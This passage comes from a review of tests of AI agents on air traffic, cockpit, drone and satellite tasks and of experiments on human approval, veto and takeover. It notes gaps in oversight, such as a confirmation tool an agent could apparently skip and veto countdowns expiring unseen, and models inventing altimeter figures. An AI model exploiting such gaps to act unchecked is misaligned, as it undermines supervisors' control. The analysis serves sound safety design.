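The counts of fuel and manoeuvres used carry over when the link drops, because otherwise an agent might get a fresh allowance each time. An unused approval expires when the link drops because the person who gave it can no longer withdraw it.

Reconnection carries its own risks. The aircraft may have changed its route, the controller has rearranged traffic around the lost-link plan, and old commands may still be waiting in a queue. If control returned to the pilot automatically with the link, an aircraft at the edge of radio coverage could switch between following its lost-link plan and following its pilot every few minutes. Volume VI prevents this by requiring an action from the remote pilot after a declared loss. It also requires a signal to both the pilot and the aircraft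 that the link is back.

The volume leaves the rest to the operations manual. Under a sensible procedure, the aircraft would first wait until the link has been good for, say, a minute, and discard every command sent before the loss. According to the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, ICAO's security requirements include protection against replayed messages, which helps keep out old commands. The aircraft would then report its position, its fuel, the plan it is following and everything the agent did in the meantime. The pilot would check this report and agree the next move with the controller before taking over, since an unexpected return to the original route could be as disruptive as the loss of the link.

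The agent should regain its permissions last, after the pilot has taken control and someone has checked whether the agent behaved sensibly while unsupervised. Spacecraft teams are used to this order. After a spacecraft enters safe mode, they often spend days reading telemetry and restoring equipment piece by piece before they let it resume its stored sequence.

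## Tests of AI agents on operational tasks

Researchers have begun to test agents on the daily work of controllers, pilots and spacecraft operators, nearly always in simulators. Most of the tests are small, and several used older models, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The tests are more useful as evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make, because operators need to know which of those mistakes their limits on agents would catch.

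### Keeping aircraft apart

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, tested two agents on the practical exam that NATS gives trainee controllers. Each agent controlled a fictional sector called Medway in three 30-minute simulated sessions. An instructor watched and graded each session, and a separate assessor then marked the agent satisfactory or unsatisfactory in each area. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

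Neither agent contains a language model. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules, which its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. Falcon plans a series of waypoints and heights for each aircraft, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps adjusting the plan to make it safe and efficient. Both gave their instructions through a programming interface instead of by radio, and the exam left out two of the six areas in which NATS grades its trainees, communication and human factors. These are the grades that Carvell and colleagues report for the other four:

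| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk's developers used the January comments to make it detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. Hawk seems to have taken the same three exercises in August, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic.

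Hawk failed on safety, although it never let two aircraft get too close. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six cases in which Hawk broke the fail-safe rule for clearances. In those six cases, the aircraft would have stayed apart only if nothing unexpected happened.

The stricter standard also gets more information out of a short test. If an agent has no losses of separation in three sessions totaling an hour and a half, its true rate could still be as high as two an hour, at the 95% confidence level. Six lapses in method over the same period are enough to show a problem.

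The grades depend on judgement, but instructors moderately agree on them. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 sessions, some run by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between the instructors' scores was 0.59, and they agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) trained Qwen-Math-7B, a small open language model, to keep delivery drones apart in simulated airspace over Frisco, Texas. At each step the model chose whether a drone should speed up, hold its speed or slow down. The correct answers came from fixed rules that the researchers had written. The model chose correctly 27% of the time before training and 88% afterwards.

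Sharifi and colleagues then had the trained model fly ten drones among others that followed the rules directly. There were still between 1.0 and 1.9 near mid-air collisions per run, depending on the layout of the routes, compared with between 3.4 and 4.0 for the untrained model. Only 52% to 77% of the trained model's drones avoided them entirely.

A drone makes many decisions in one flight, so errors add up even at 88% accuracy. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten correct decisions in a row would be 0.88¹⁰, or 28%. Many errors do no harm, and only a traffic simulation can show which ones do. The rules that supplied the correct answers can also be used to control the drones directly, without the language model. Sharifi and colleagues leave a comparison with rule-based methods to future work, so it is not clear what an operator would gain from using the model here.

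### Sounding like a controller

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could handle an air traffic controller's side of radio exchanges. The researchers transcribed the radio exchanges from a real sightseeing flight by a Cessna around San Francisco Bay and fed the pilot's transmissions to each model one at a time, over 36 exchanges. Six of the nine models were open: Qwen2.5 in three sizes, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mixtral-8x7B. The other three were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

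The five prompts ranged from a brief description of the role to a long list of rules. Each model ran with and without an example transcript from another flight, and with either its own earlier replies or the real controller's in the conversation history. Three repetitions of every combination produced 540 conversations.

The main automatic measure was ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of a reply with what the real controller said. It finds the longest series of words, *L*, that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the two texts have *m* and *n* words, the score in its usual form is

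2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

The best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the example and the real controller's history, scored 0.31.

Suppose the real controller said "climb and maintain five thousand". A model that replies "descend and maintain five thousand" matches four words out of five and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.8, although it has sent the aircraft the wrong way. "Climb to five thousand feet" is correct but scores only 0.6. A controller can also have several safe choices at a given moment, but the score reflects only similarity to the one this controller chose. A score of 0.31 is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety, as a score of 0.9 would be. ROUGE-L ranked the nine models in almost the same order as a more careful assessment, so it may still help developers choose between models.

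GPT-5.5 made that assessment by rating 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for handling callsigns and for brevity, but 2.1 for giving the right instruction. The rated replies were the 25 in each configuration that most resembled the real controller's, so the rest were probably worse. A human expert rated 180 of them again and scored them about a point higher on average, but also gave the lowest scores for giving the right instruction. The expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate.

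The test was unfair to the models in that they had no radar picture. A human controller who knew only what the pilot had said could not reliably choose a safe heading either. Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that the models lacked live traffic and weather data, and consider adding such data a more promising way to improve performance than writing longer prompts. The study therefore does not show how well GPT-5.4 would control traffic if it had this data.

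When the history contained the real controller's transmissions, with wind reports and altimeter settings, the models began to give such figures too, but they lacked the real values and made them up. A wrong altimeter setting is dangerous because it makes the pilot fly at the wrong height, by about 100 feet for every tenth of an inch of mercury, and a made-up setting looks just like a real one. A system that inserts the current setting from the weather feed, instead of letting the model write it, would eliminate this error.

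The longest prompt contained a list of permitted frequencies, warnings about earlier errors and many other restrictions. With the example flight included, it reduced the average ROUGE-L score from 0.24 to 0.16. Models began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each "Roger" in the history made another more likely. When the researchers replaced the history with the real controller's words, most of the loss disappeared. An operator could enforce the same list of frequencies with a gate outside the model, without lengthening the prompt.

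### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 73 emergency tasks in two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44-180. The model acted as the pilot who monitors the instruments and operates the switches while another pilot flies. To restart an engine, for instance, the model had to set the fuel and ignition controls, and the simulated engine started only if the necessary conditions were met.

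A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal and never broke a safety constraint, even briefly. GPT-5.6-sol scored highest, at 72.6%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 59.4% and Qwen3.7-max at 58.9%. The nine open-weight models, from the GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax, Nex and Qwen families, scored between 12.3% and 53.0%.

Each model attempted each task three times. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times on 39 of the 73 tasks (53.4%) and in 42 of 102 runs on the other 34. Its overall success rate was 72.6%, so if its failures had been spread at random, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 38% of the tasks (0.726³). Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which an operator can leave out of the action envelope. But three runs per task are too few to establish that the model is reliable on the 39.

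Across all the models, 1,604 of the 2,628 runs failed. In two-thirds of the failures, the model achieved the critical outcome, such as a running engine, but left some of the remaining goals unmet. In only 20 failures, the model finished the task but broke a safety constraint on the way. GPT-5.6-sol broke a safety constraint in 6 of its 219 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in one.

Action envelopes mainly guard against wrong actions, which are rarer than omissions. A gate can block the agent from turning on a fuel pump during a fire, but it does nothing about a switch that the agent failed to turn off. To catch omissions, the operator needs a second check that compares the aircraft's final state with the checklist, and someone has to decide how long the agent may take before a missing step counts as an omission.

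The models had to work from memory, because Yuan and colleagues gave them neither the text of the emergency procedures nor a tool for looking up a checklist. Pilots learn some emergency steps by heart but read most of the rest. An agent given the right checklist might well omit much less, so these scores probably underestimate how well a sensibly designed assistant using the same models could do.

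### Checking the plan before it takes effect

A drone can search the wrong valley while staying within all its speed and position limits. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) tested a check for such mistakes in simulated searches for missing people. It defines a Cognition Envelope as a layer of run-time assurance that uses outside evidence, uncertainty and cost to decide whether a system may act on the output of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as a language model). Formally, the envelope has five parts: a proposed decision *d*, the evidence *e*, an independent model *M*, the score *s* = *M*(*d*, *e*) and a gate *G* that acts on the score.

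In the tests, a drone has photographed a possible clue, such as a pair of red mittens. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the paper also calls GPT-4.0, describes the clue, judges whether it is relevant and proposes areas to search. The independent model, which is not a language model, estimates how likely the person is to be in each area from how far they could have walked and from features that tend to attract lost people, such as trails and shorelines. A simpler program checks the time and battery power the search would take.

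The gate uses two numbers for each proposed area. The first is its percentile rank *r* among all the areas, where 1 is the most likely. The second is the ratio *ρ* of its probability score to that of the most likely area. The gate then

- **accepts** the plan if both *r* and *ρ* reach their acceptance thresholds,
- **alerts** a person if it has not accepted the plan but either number reaches a lower threshold, and
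- **rejects** the plan otherwise.

The thresholds change with the independent model's uncertainty *H*, which runs from 0, when one area stands out clearly, to 1, when all are equally likely. For the percentile rank, for instance, the acceptance threshold is

*r*(*H*) = *r*_strict + *H* (*r*_loose − *r*_strict).

If the strict value were 0.9 and the loose one 0.6, an *H* of 0.5 would give a threshold of 0.75.

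The gate therefore becomes more permissive as the independent model becomes less certain. More weak plans reach a person instead of being rejected, as the designers intended, but more borderline plans also go ahead without human review. That is reasonable for a search, where no area is clearly better and a wrong choice mostly wastes battery power. For firing a thruster, the acceptance threshold should rise as the model becomes less certain.

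The researchers first ran the gate without telling the independent model about the clue:

| Location of the clue | Tests | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, within the likely search area | 240 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Remote, probably outside it | 120 | 26% | 30% | 44% |

These add up to 360 tests, but the paper's description of the design gives 350.

The gate evidently responds to distance, but it is harder to tell whether it stopped the bad plans, because the results do not include an independent assessment of each plan. All of these plans followed from clues that GPT-4o classified as relevant. If a missing child's mittens turn up beyond the child's estimated walking range, the estimate is probably wrong. When the researchers updated the independent model with the clue, more plans passed in both groups.

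However, the update also makes the check less independent, because it relies on GPT-4o's classification of the clue as relevant. If GPT-4o wrongly attributed a stranger's hat to the missing person, it would propose a search around the hat, and the update would raise the estimated probability there too. This did not happen in the tests, where GPT-4o dismissed all ten irrelevant clues and missed 3 of 50 relevant ones. But ten correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about a quarter on irrelevant clues, and some of those clues were easy, such as an old boot in a search for a three-year-old girl.

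In *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, Campanelli and Hiebl (2025) of the German Aerospace Center relied on a person to check their AI agents. They connected the agents to NASA's simulator for small satellites and ran models such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on local computers. One agent compares telemetry with fixed rules, another writes summaries for the operator, and a third looks up procedures, diagnoses faults and proposes commands. The paper illustrates the workflow with a simulated solar array that is losing power.

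Fixed rules were probably a good choice for the first step. *PHOENIX* cites tests by Liu and colleagues in which off-the-shelf language models handled single telemetry signals reasonably well but failed when they had to interpret several together.

Before the third agent sends a command, it displays the command with its reasons and waits for the operator to click "Confirm" or "Reject". The agent has one tool for requesting confirmation and another for sending commands, and its system prompt tells it to use them in that order. This is a weak safeguard because a model that skipped the first tool could apparently still use the second. A separate gate would prevent that, but the protection would still depend on whether operators notice a bad proposal.

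### When time is short

*ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) reports one of the few tests outside a simulator. In September 2025, an agent ran on a computer mounted on the outside of the International Space Station. A learned controller was already adjusting 15 processor cores to do as much computing as possible without overheating. The agent, built on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, had an extremely narrow action envelope. It could not adjust the cores directly. It read summaries of recent performance and set a single number, which determined how much the controller experimented with new behaviour.

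The model had to share a single processor core with the controller and other software, and it had no specialised AI chip, so it took between 40 seconds and more than eight minutes to answer. Mousist had it review the controller at fixed intervals and counted how often the temperature went over the limit:

| Test | Review interval | Violations without the agent | Violations with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
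| Laboratory | 60 minutes | 89 | 51 |
| Space station | 15 minutes | 66 | 82 |
| Space station | 90 minutes | 66 | 22 |

The station orbits the Earth every 90 minutes and spends about half that time in sunlight. With a 15-minute interval, the agent's advice was often based on conditions that had changed by the time it arrived. With a 90-minute interval, the advice was based on a whole orbit and applied to the next one, which was much the same. Average processor use also rose from 40% to 48%, so the agent did not prevent overheating merely by reducing the processor's workload.

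Mousist's explanation is plausible, but the longer interval also cut the agent's maximum number of adjustments from 96 a day to 16 and gave it six times as much data for each one. Some of the improvement might have come from an ordinary rate limit. The first result on the station could also be partly chance, because the counts varied a lot, with standard deviations of 24 without the agent and 33 with it. The improvement with the longer interval is more convincing because it is large.

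Delay matters even more between drones. Sharifi and colleagues' model needed about 0.2 seconds per drone, and the total time grew in proportion to the number of drones, so with ten drones each would get a new decision about every two seconds. At the top speed in their simulation, 45 m/s, two drones flying towards each other would come about 180 metres closer in that time.

The *SatMend* experiments involved a different kind of time limit, the short periods in which a ground station can reach a satellite. The agents, built on gpt-6.1-sol at a low reasoning setting, worked on the ground to repair faulty software in simulated groups of 16 to 64 satellites. The agents had ten minutes, and the first contact period ended after 90 seconds. They could inspect and change the code for each version of the software, but a separate program built, tested and delivered every repair, then checked that the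 repaired application worked on its satellite.

SatMend restored 192 of 224 faulty applications in time. The best earlier repair agent, using the same model, restored 124, and a conventional table of recovery rules restored 36. The rules could restart an application or restore its configuration but could not repair code, and 140 of the 224 applications had code faults. In the hardest case, with 64 satellites and a fault in the one that relayed messages to the others, SatMend restored 32 of 64.

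Much of SatMend's advantage came from sending each repair as soon as it passed the tests. When the researchers held back the same code repairs until all were ready, the number of restored applications in one case fell from 32 to 8. Lengthening the first contact period from 90 to 270 seconds helped less, raising SatMend's average recovery rate from 91.7% to 95.8%.

These results are fairly strong evidence against requiring a person to approve every repair when contact periods are short. In one run with 16 satellites, the last repair passed its tests after 55 seconds and every application was working after 79. A one-minute review of that repair would have outlasted the contact period, and the next contact period began at 156 seconds. But the researchers chose the ten-minute deadline. If the satellites can wait in a safe state, missing one contact period may do little harm, and an engineer has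 time to read the code.

The test was also narrower than the total of 224 suggests. The faulty applications were copies of a few components with five kinds of fault. An agent that repairs one version correctly can send the same repair to many satellites, so one good repair produces many successes. In real operations, a bad repair that passed the tests would spread just as widely. No run broke a working application, but an operator could still reasonably send each repair to a single satellite first.

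### What simulation leaves out

The people in these simulations mostly follow instructions. The pilot in Ghazanfari and colleagues' study follows a fixed transcript and never questions a wrong instruction. A real pilot might catch the error but would then need another exchange on a busy frequency. The test measures neither effect. Project Bluebird's aircraft received their instructions through software, so no pilot misheard one or read it back incorrectly.

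Researchers often check one simulator against another. Carvell and colleagues compared Project Bluebird's simulated flight paths with those from the simulators at NATS's training college. In the three exercises, the average horizontal difference was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less, which is small compared with the five nautical miles required between aircraft. This shows that the agents faced nearly the same exam as the trainees. The comparison did not measure how closely either simulator matches real traffic on a windy day, and researchers could switch the wind off for agents that could not handle it.

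The emergencies were also well defined. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from the aircraft handbooks, so each had a known solution, and in the SatMend experiments the researchers introduced every fault themselves. Nobody tested what the agents do when the handbook is wrong for the situation, or when two faults require opposite actions.

Some newer tests include difficulties that earlier ones left out. *PhysAI-Bench* (2026) describes a test by Ferrag and colleagues in which drone agents must cope with network delays and lost data. *AstroMemBench* (2026) has 2,240 test items on whether spacecraft agents can use what happened earlier in a long mission, for instance to resume a task at the right step. *SpaceMind* (2026) moved an agent for inspecting and servicing satellites from a simulator to a laboratory robot without changing its code, and tested it around 3D-printed spacecraft models one metre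 across. Laboratory conditions still differ from those in orbit, because a laboratory has air, steady power and somebody close enough to stop the robot.

Measuring how often rare failures occur would take far more testing than any of these projects has done. To show with 95% confidence that an agent loses separation less than once in 10,000 hours, researchers would need about 30,000 hours without a loss. That is 60,000 half-hour sessions like the three that Hawk took. Computers could run them, but instructors could not watch them all, so software would have to do most of the grading. It would have to detect unsafe clearances even when no aircraft came too close, as Hawk's assessor did. Carvell and colleagues are still working on ways to measure this automatically.

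## Experiments on human approval and takeover

The mistakes that agents make in simulators would matter much less if a supervisor caught each one before it took effect. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have tested how well people catch such mistakes, mostly with older kinds of automation. They often find signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's proposal without looking hard enough for evidence against it. People can show this bias even when they work hard on the problem.

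### Experienced pilots and a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather with the help of a computer system. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each worked through the same four cases using one of three versions of the system. All three versions let pilots sketch a route on a map and see how much time and fuel it would take.

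In the third case, scattered thunderstorms lay between Cheyenne and San Antonio. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain. When it searched for a route with no turbulence or rain, it chose an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged, although a western route was safer.

| Help from the computer | Pilots who chose the bad route | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction |
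|---|---|---|
| Calculates time and fuel for the pilot's own routes | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Also finds a route when the pilot asks | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Also suggests a route without being asked | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The groups were small, so a gap as large as the one between 1 and 4 out of 10 would occur about 30% of the time even if the versions made no difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how pilots make mistakes than of how often they make them.

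Nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion explored alternatives in detail. Several worked out the western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end, and rejected the route for that reason alone. They then fell back on the computer's route without considering whether it was worse. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. An operator's logs could therefore show that supervisors looked at an alternative before approving every plan, even if some of those approvals were bad.

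Having to find their own routes made pilots less efficient. In another case, four of the ten went around the wrong side of a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the group had not looked at the wind map. Nearly all the pilots with more help chose the better side.

### Consent under time pressure

Olson's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), supervised by Nadine Sarter, examined pilots who had to consent to changes proposed by the automation. Thirty pilots flew eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict. Either the controller's clearance contained incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately.

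The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when they had little time. They did worst when the clearance was fine but the automation implemented it badly, and they were most likely to miss such a conflict if the automation did more than they expected. According to Olson, the pilots could not predict what the automation would do, and its displays did not give them enough information to notice what it had done. Both problems are likely to be worse with an agent that puts together new sequences of actions.

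High trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both made pilots worse at detecting conflicts. Telling supervisors to be suspicious of an agent may therefore not help much. Perhaps pilots who distrust a system also know less about how it normally behaves, which would make abnormal behaviour harder to recognise.

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced controllers with a tool that warns of conflicts between aircraft. In the simulation, pilots chose their own routes and controllers intervened only if aircraft came too close. The tool improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

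A conflict-detection tool can be worth keeping even if controllers detect fewer conflicts when it fails than they would without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers detect 90% of conflicts by themselves, 99% with a working tool and only 50% when the tool fails. If the tool works 99% of the time, they miss 1.5% of conflicts instead of 10%, but a third of those misses occur in the 1% of cases when it fails. An operator that adopts the tool would have fewer accidents overall, but should expect a larger share of them to follow a tool failure.

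### Explained and personalised advice

SESAR projects have tried to make advice easier for controllers to accept by explaining it or adapting it to the person. In an earlier project, MUFASA, controllers agreed with advice more often and responded faster when it replayed their own past solutions. But they still sometimes rejected those solutions, so Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran a follow-up with 14 controllers to find out why (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*). One possible reason is bias against the source, since the controllers wrongly believed that the advice came from automation. Another is that people do not always solve the same problem in the same way. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor has found a mistake.

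Westin, Borst and colleagues report on a later project, MAHALO, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. An agent handled routine traffic and proposed a turn to resolve a conflict between two aircraft. The results cover 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The advice imitated the individual controller, imitated the group, or came from a model that optimised the solution without imitating anyone. The controllers saw the turn alone, with a diagram of safe headings, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

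Personalised advice did better than optimised advice in Sweden. In one Italian scenario, however, controllers preferred the optimised advice and changed its planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personalised advice. Westin and colleagues had too little data to train stable personal models, so they built the models by hand from patterns in each controller's earlier solutions, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

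The explanations had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded, though the trend was towards less agreement when controllers had more information. Westin and colleagues reasonably argue that this isn't a failure. An explanation should help people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice, and a controller who can see how much separation the agent is aiming for can tell when it differs from their own preference.

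MAHALO measured acceptance but not whether controllers noticed bad advice. Personalisation might make bad advice harder to spot, because an agent that imitates a controller's habits will tend to repeat the controller's habitual mistakes, which the controller is least likely to notice.

In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues compared a plain display of the proposed solution, a heat map of safe and dangerous paths, and a step-by-step storyboard. All 11 experienced participants, most of them instructors, preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Of the 10 trainees, six preferred the plain display, three the heat map and one the storyboard. The trainees also trusted the advice more than the experienced participants did. Some participants, mostly trainees, said that a proposal different from their own made them doubt their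 own solution, which is useful only if the computer is right.

EASA separates explanations for a system's users from those for its designers and auditors. Hurter and colleagues' *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025) concentrates on users. Its results suggest that they need different explanations at different times. Participants thought detailed explanations would be more useful in training and planning than during busy traffic.

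### Newer assistants

SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) includes the UK Civil Aviation Authority's assessment of an assistant for controllers. The authority warned that frequent use under high workload could lead to automation bias. It also noted that the assistant did not show how uncertain its forecasts were and could not detect when they became less reliable. These concerns come from expert judgment rather than experiments, but they describe conditions in which a supervisor would have trouble noticing a failure.

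The project's cockpit assistant predicts unstable landing approaches but doesn't recommend corrections. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise unstable approaches and know what to do. If they are right, the assistant adds little. But people often fail to notice their own oversights, so a simulator test that counted the unstable approaches pilots failed to recognise would be more convincing than the focus groups.

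In *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System*, Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built SpaceHMchat, a language-model assistant that diagnoses faults in satellites' power systems and suggests maintenance, while people keep full command. SpaceHMchat's precision in locating faults was over 90%, so up to one in ten of the faults it names could be wrong.

Junior staff would handle most routine work with SpaceHMchat, and could get some of its results without understanding the method behind them. Senior engineers would step in only for difficult cases. This would save an operator with thousands of satellites a lot of expert time, but the people most likely to notice a wrong diagnosis would no longer do routine checks. The reported accuracy is for the assistant alone. Researchers could test the whole arrangement by giving junior staff some wrong diagnoses and counting how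 many they accept.

### Approval compared with veto

Approval and veto treat a supervisor's silence differently, and they also give the supervisor different work. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied this with 12 people, a mix of students and military personnel, who each supervised four simulated military drones. Three people used each version of the software:

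- a table of the drones' schedules,
- the same information as a timeline,
- the timeline with recommendations for moving deadlines away from busy periods, or
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the person had up to 30 seconds to veto.

Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. In the calmer session, the four versions produced similar scores. In the busier session, the group that received recommendations did worst, because they kept asking to postpone deadlines to fix bottlenecks the computer predicted for later. The group with the veto did about as well as the groups with only a table or a timeline.

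The veto group also understood the current situation best, probably because it had less to do, but the difference was only marginally significant. It was no better at predicting what would happen next. It also fired on more cancelled targets than the groups with the timeline or the recommendations, which Cummings and Mitchell interpret as automation bias.

I doubt this interpretation, because the group with the table also made more of these errors, and its members fired every weapon themselves. The differences between groups also weren't statistically significant. Workload had a clearer effect. Seven of the eight wrong shots came in the busy session, out of nominally 36 opportunities, and the other came in the calmer session, out of 24.

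The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare approval with veto, since the recommendations were about schedules and the veto was about weapons. Cummings and Mitchell summarise two studies by Ruff and colleagues that come closer, in which each person supervised up to four drones. Approving each action worked better than manual control. In the first study, people also performed best and were most aware when they approved each action, ahead of when they had a veto, but a later study found no difference. A better test would have the same agent propose the same actions and change only what happens when the supervisor doesn't answer.

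### One supervisor with several vehicles

A supervisor of several vehicles may not see a request in time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any estimate of how many drones one person can handle must include the time drones spend waiting for that person, because long waits could cause the whole system to fail.

Waiting times grow much faster than the number of drones. As an illustration, suppose that each drone needs attention at random, on average once every ten minutes, and that requests take an average of *s* = 1 minute, with an exponential distribution. If the supervisor is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of

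*ρs* / (1 − *ρ*),

and the probability that a request waits longer than *t* is *ρ*e^(−(1 − *ρ*)*t*/*s*).

The example now includes an occasional bad action and assumes that the supervisor catches 60% of the bad actions they look at, about the same rate as the pilots when the flight-planning computer suggested the bad route.

| | 4 drones | 8 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor busy | 40% of the time | 80% of the time |
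| Average wait | 40 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 30-second veto runs out before the supervisor looks | 30% | 72% |
| Bad action goes ahead with approval | 40% | 40% |
| Bad action goes ahead with a veto | 58% | 83% |

Doubling the number of drones makes the wait for human review six times as long. An agent that needs approval then takes its good actions late. With eight drones, an agent that can act when a countdown ends takes most of its actions before anyone has looked at them. The figures are optimistic for both arrangements because they assume that reviewing an action uses none of the countdown and that busy people check as carefully as less busy ones.

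I would therefore choose approval, despite the delay, for actions that nobody can undo, such as firing a thruster. A veto makes more sense when waiting is dangerous or the supervisor can reverse the action afterwards. The operator should also measure how often countdowns run out before the supervisor opens the request, because if this happens often, the agent is in practice acting alone.

People cope in different ways when they have too many vehicles to supervise. In the busy session of the four-drone experiment, one participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, missed six targets and sent a drone through a dangerous area. These are only two people, but the first strategy seems worth building into the system, so that a supervisor could put some drones into a safe state, such as circling in clear airspace, and return to them later.

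### How long a takeover takes

A supervisor who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, work out what the agent has done and then act. The experiments include few measurements of how long this takes. The participant who tried to manage all four drones let one circle over a target for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following its plan. The simulation ran at about four times normal speed, so that figure doesn't translate directly to real flights, but it shows that noticing the problem can account for much of the delay.

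Other response times are set by the design of the system or the experiment. Designers of collision avoidance systems assume that a pilot reacts within five seconds, but the pilot only has to follow a displayed instruction. In the experiment by Hurter and colleagues, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then had to study the proposed solution for at least 30 seconds before drawing their own, so the experiment could not show whether they needed less time.

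The slowest takeovers matter more than the average. The drone that needs 250 metres to stop if its supervisor reacts in 10 seconds needs 650 metres if the supervisor takes 30. In a field one kilometre across, no point is more than 500 metres from the nearest edge, so a drone heading for that edge would leave the field before it stopped. Researchers should therefore report how long the slowest 5% of people take to take over, measured from when the agent fails without an alarm. An operator could then check whether its supervisors can take over before the vehicle leaves its limits.

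### Ways to help people catch errors

On a pessimistic reading, these experiments show that human approval provides little protection. Designers have several replies, but researchers have tested only some of them.

Showing the supervisor alternatives wasn't enough in the flight-planning study, because pilots found the better route and then rejected it over a single drawback. A display might do more if it compared the routes on the same criteria, including how badly each would turn out if the forecast were wrong. Layton and colleagues' system compared time, fuel and distance but left pilots to judge the uncertainty themselves.

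Another option is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the agent's. The closest test of this is the group of pilots who only sketched their own routes, and just one of the ten chose the bad route. But they never saw a suggestion from the computer, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who commit first would keep a good answer when the agent disagrees. Committing first also takes time, and those pilots found less efficient routes. This approach seems best suited to decisions that are hours away, such as those about planned spacecraft manoeuvres.

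Operators can also limit approval requests to rare actions with serious consequences. The evidence for this is indirect. People made more errors when they were busy or short of time, so fewer requests should let them give each one more attention. The engineers who reviewed Claude's Mars drives, for instance, could simulate a whole plan before sending it. But if the agent is nearly always right about those actions too, supervisors may still get used to approving them.

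Laboratory experiments tend to hide this problem because they present faults so often. One of the four flight-planning cases had a bad suggestion, and each of Olson's descents contained a conflict. Suppose a supervisor rejects 90% of bad recommendations and 2% of good ones. If one recommendation in four is bad, 94% of the rejections are correct, but if one in a thousand is bad, only 4% are. In service, the supervisor would learn that doubting the agent is nearly always a waste of time, and would probably doubt it less.

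Operators could counter this by inserting known errors among the real recommendations. Airport security already does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. None of the experiments here tested the method on people who supervise agents, but it measures vigilance at work instead of in a laboratory, and it makes errors common enough to be worth looking for.

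The gate would have to stop any inserted error that the supervisor approves from reaching a vehicle. The inserted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones. In Yuan and colleagues' cockpit tests, agents left something undone far more often than they broke a safety rule, so the inserted errors should include plans with a missing step.

Measuring how often one supervisor misses errors takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that the supervisor misses fewer than one error in ten, the operator needs them to catch 29 inserted errors in a row. At one inserted error per shift, that takes about six weeks of daily work. Showing a miss rate below one in a hundred requires 299 in a row, which takes more than a year. By then, the operator may have replaced the agent with a new version that makes different mistakes.

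## The record of systems in service

Operators already trust some automated systems to take over an aircraft, move a satellite or draft a route. These systems' records come from use with real pilots, weather and traffic, which the simulator tests mostly lacked.

| System | What it may do alone | What triggers it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Roll a fighter upright and pull up | A predicted crash into the ground | The pilot |
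| Garmin Autoland | Choose an airport, fly there and land | A button, or signs that the pilot cannot fly | The pilot |
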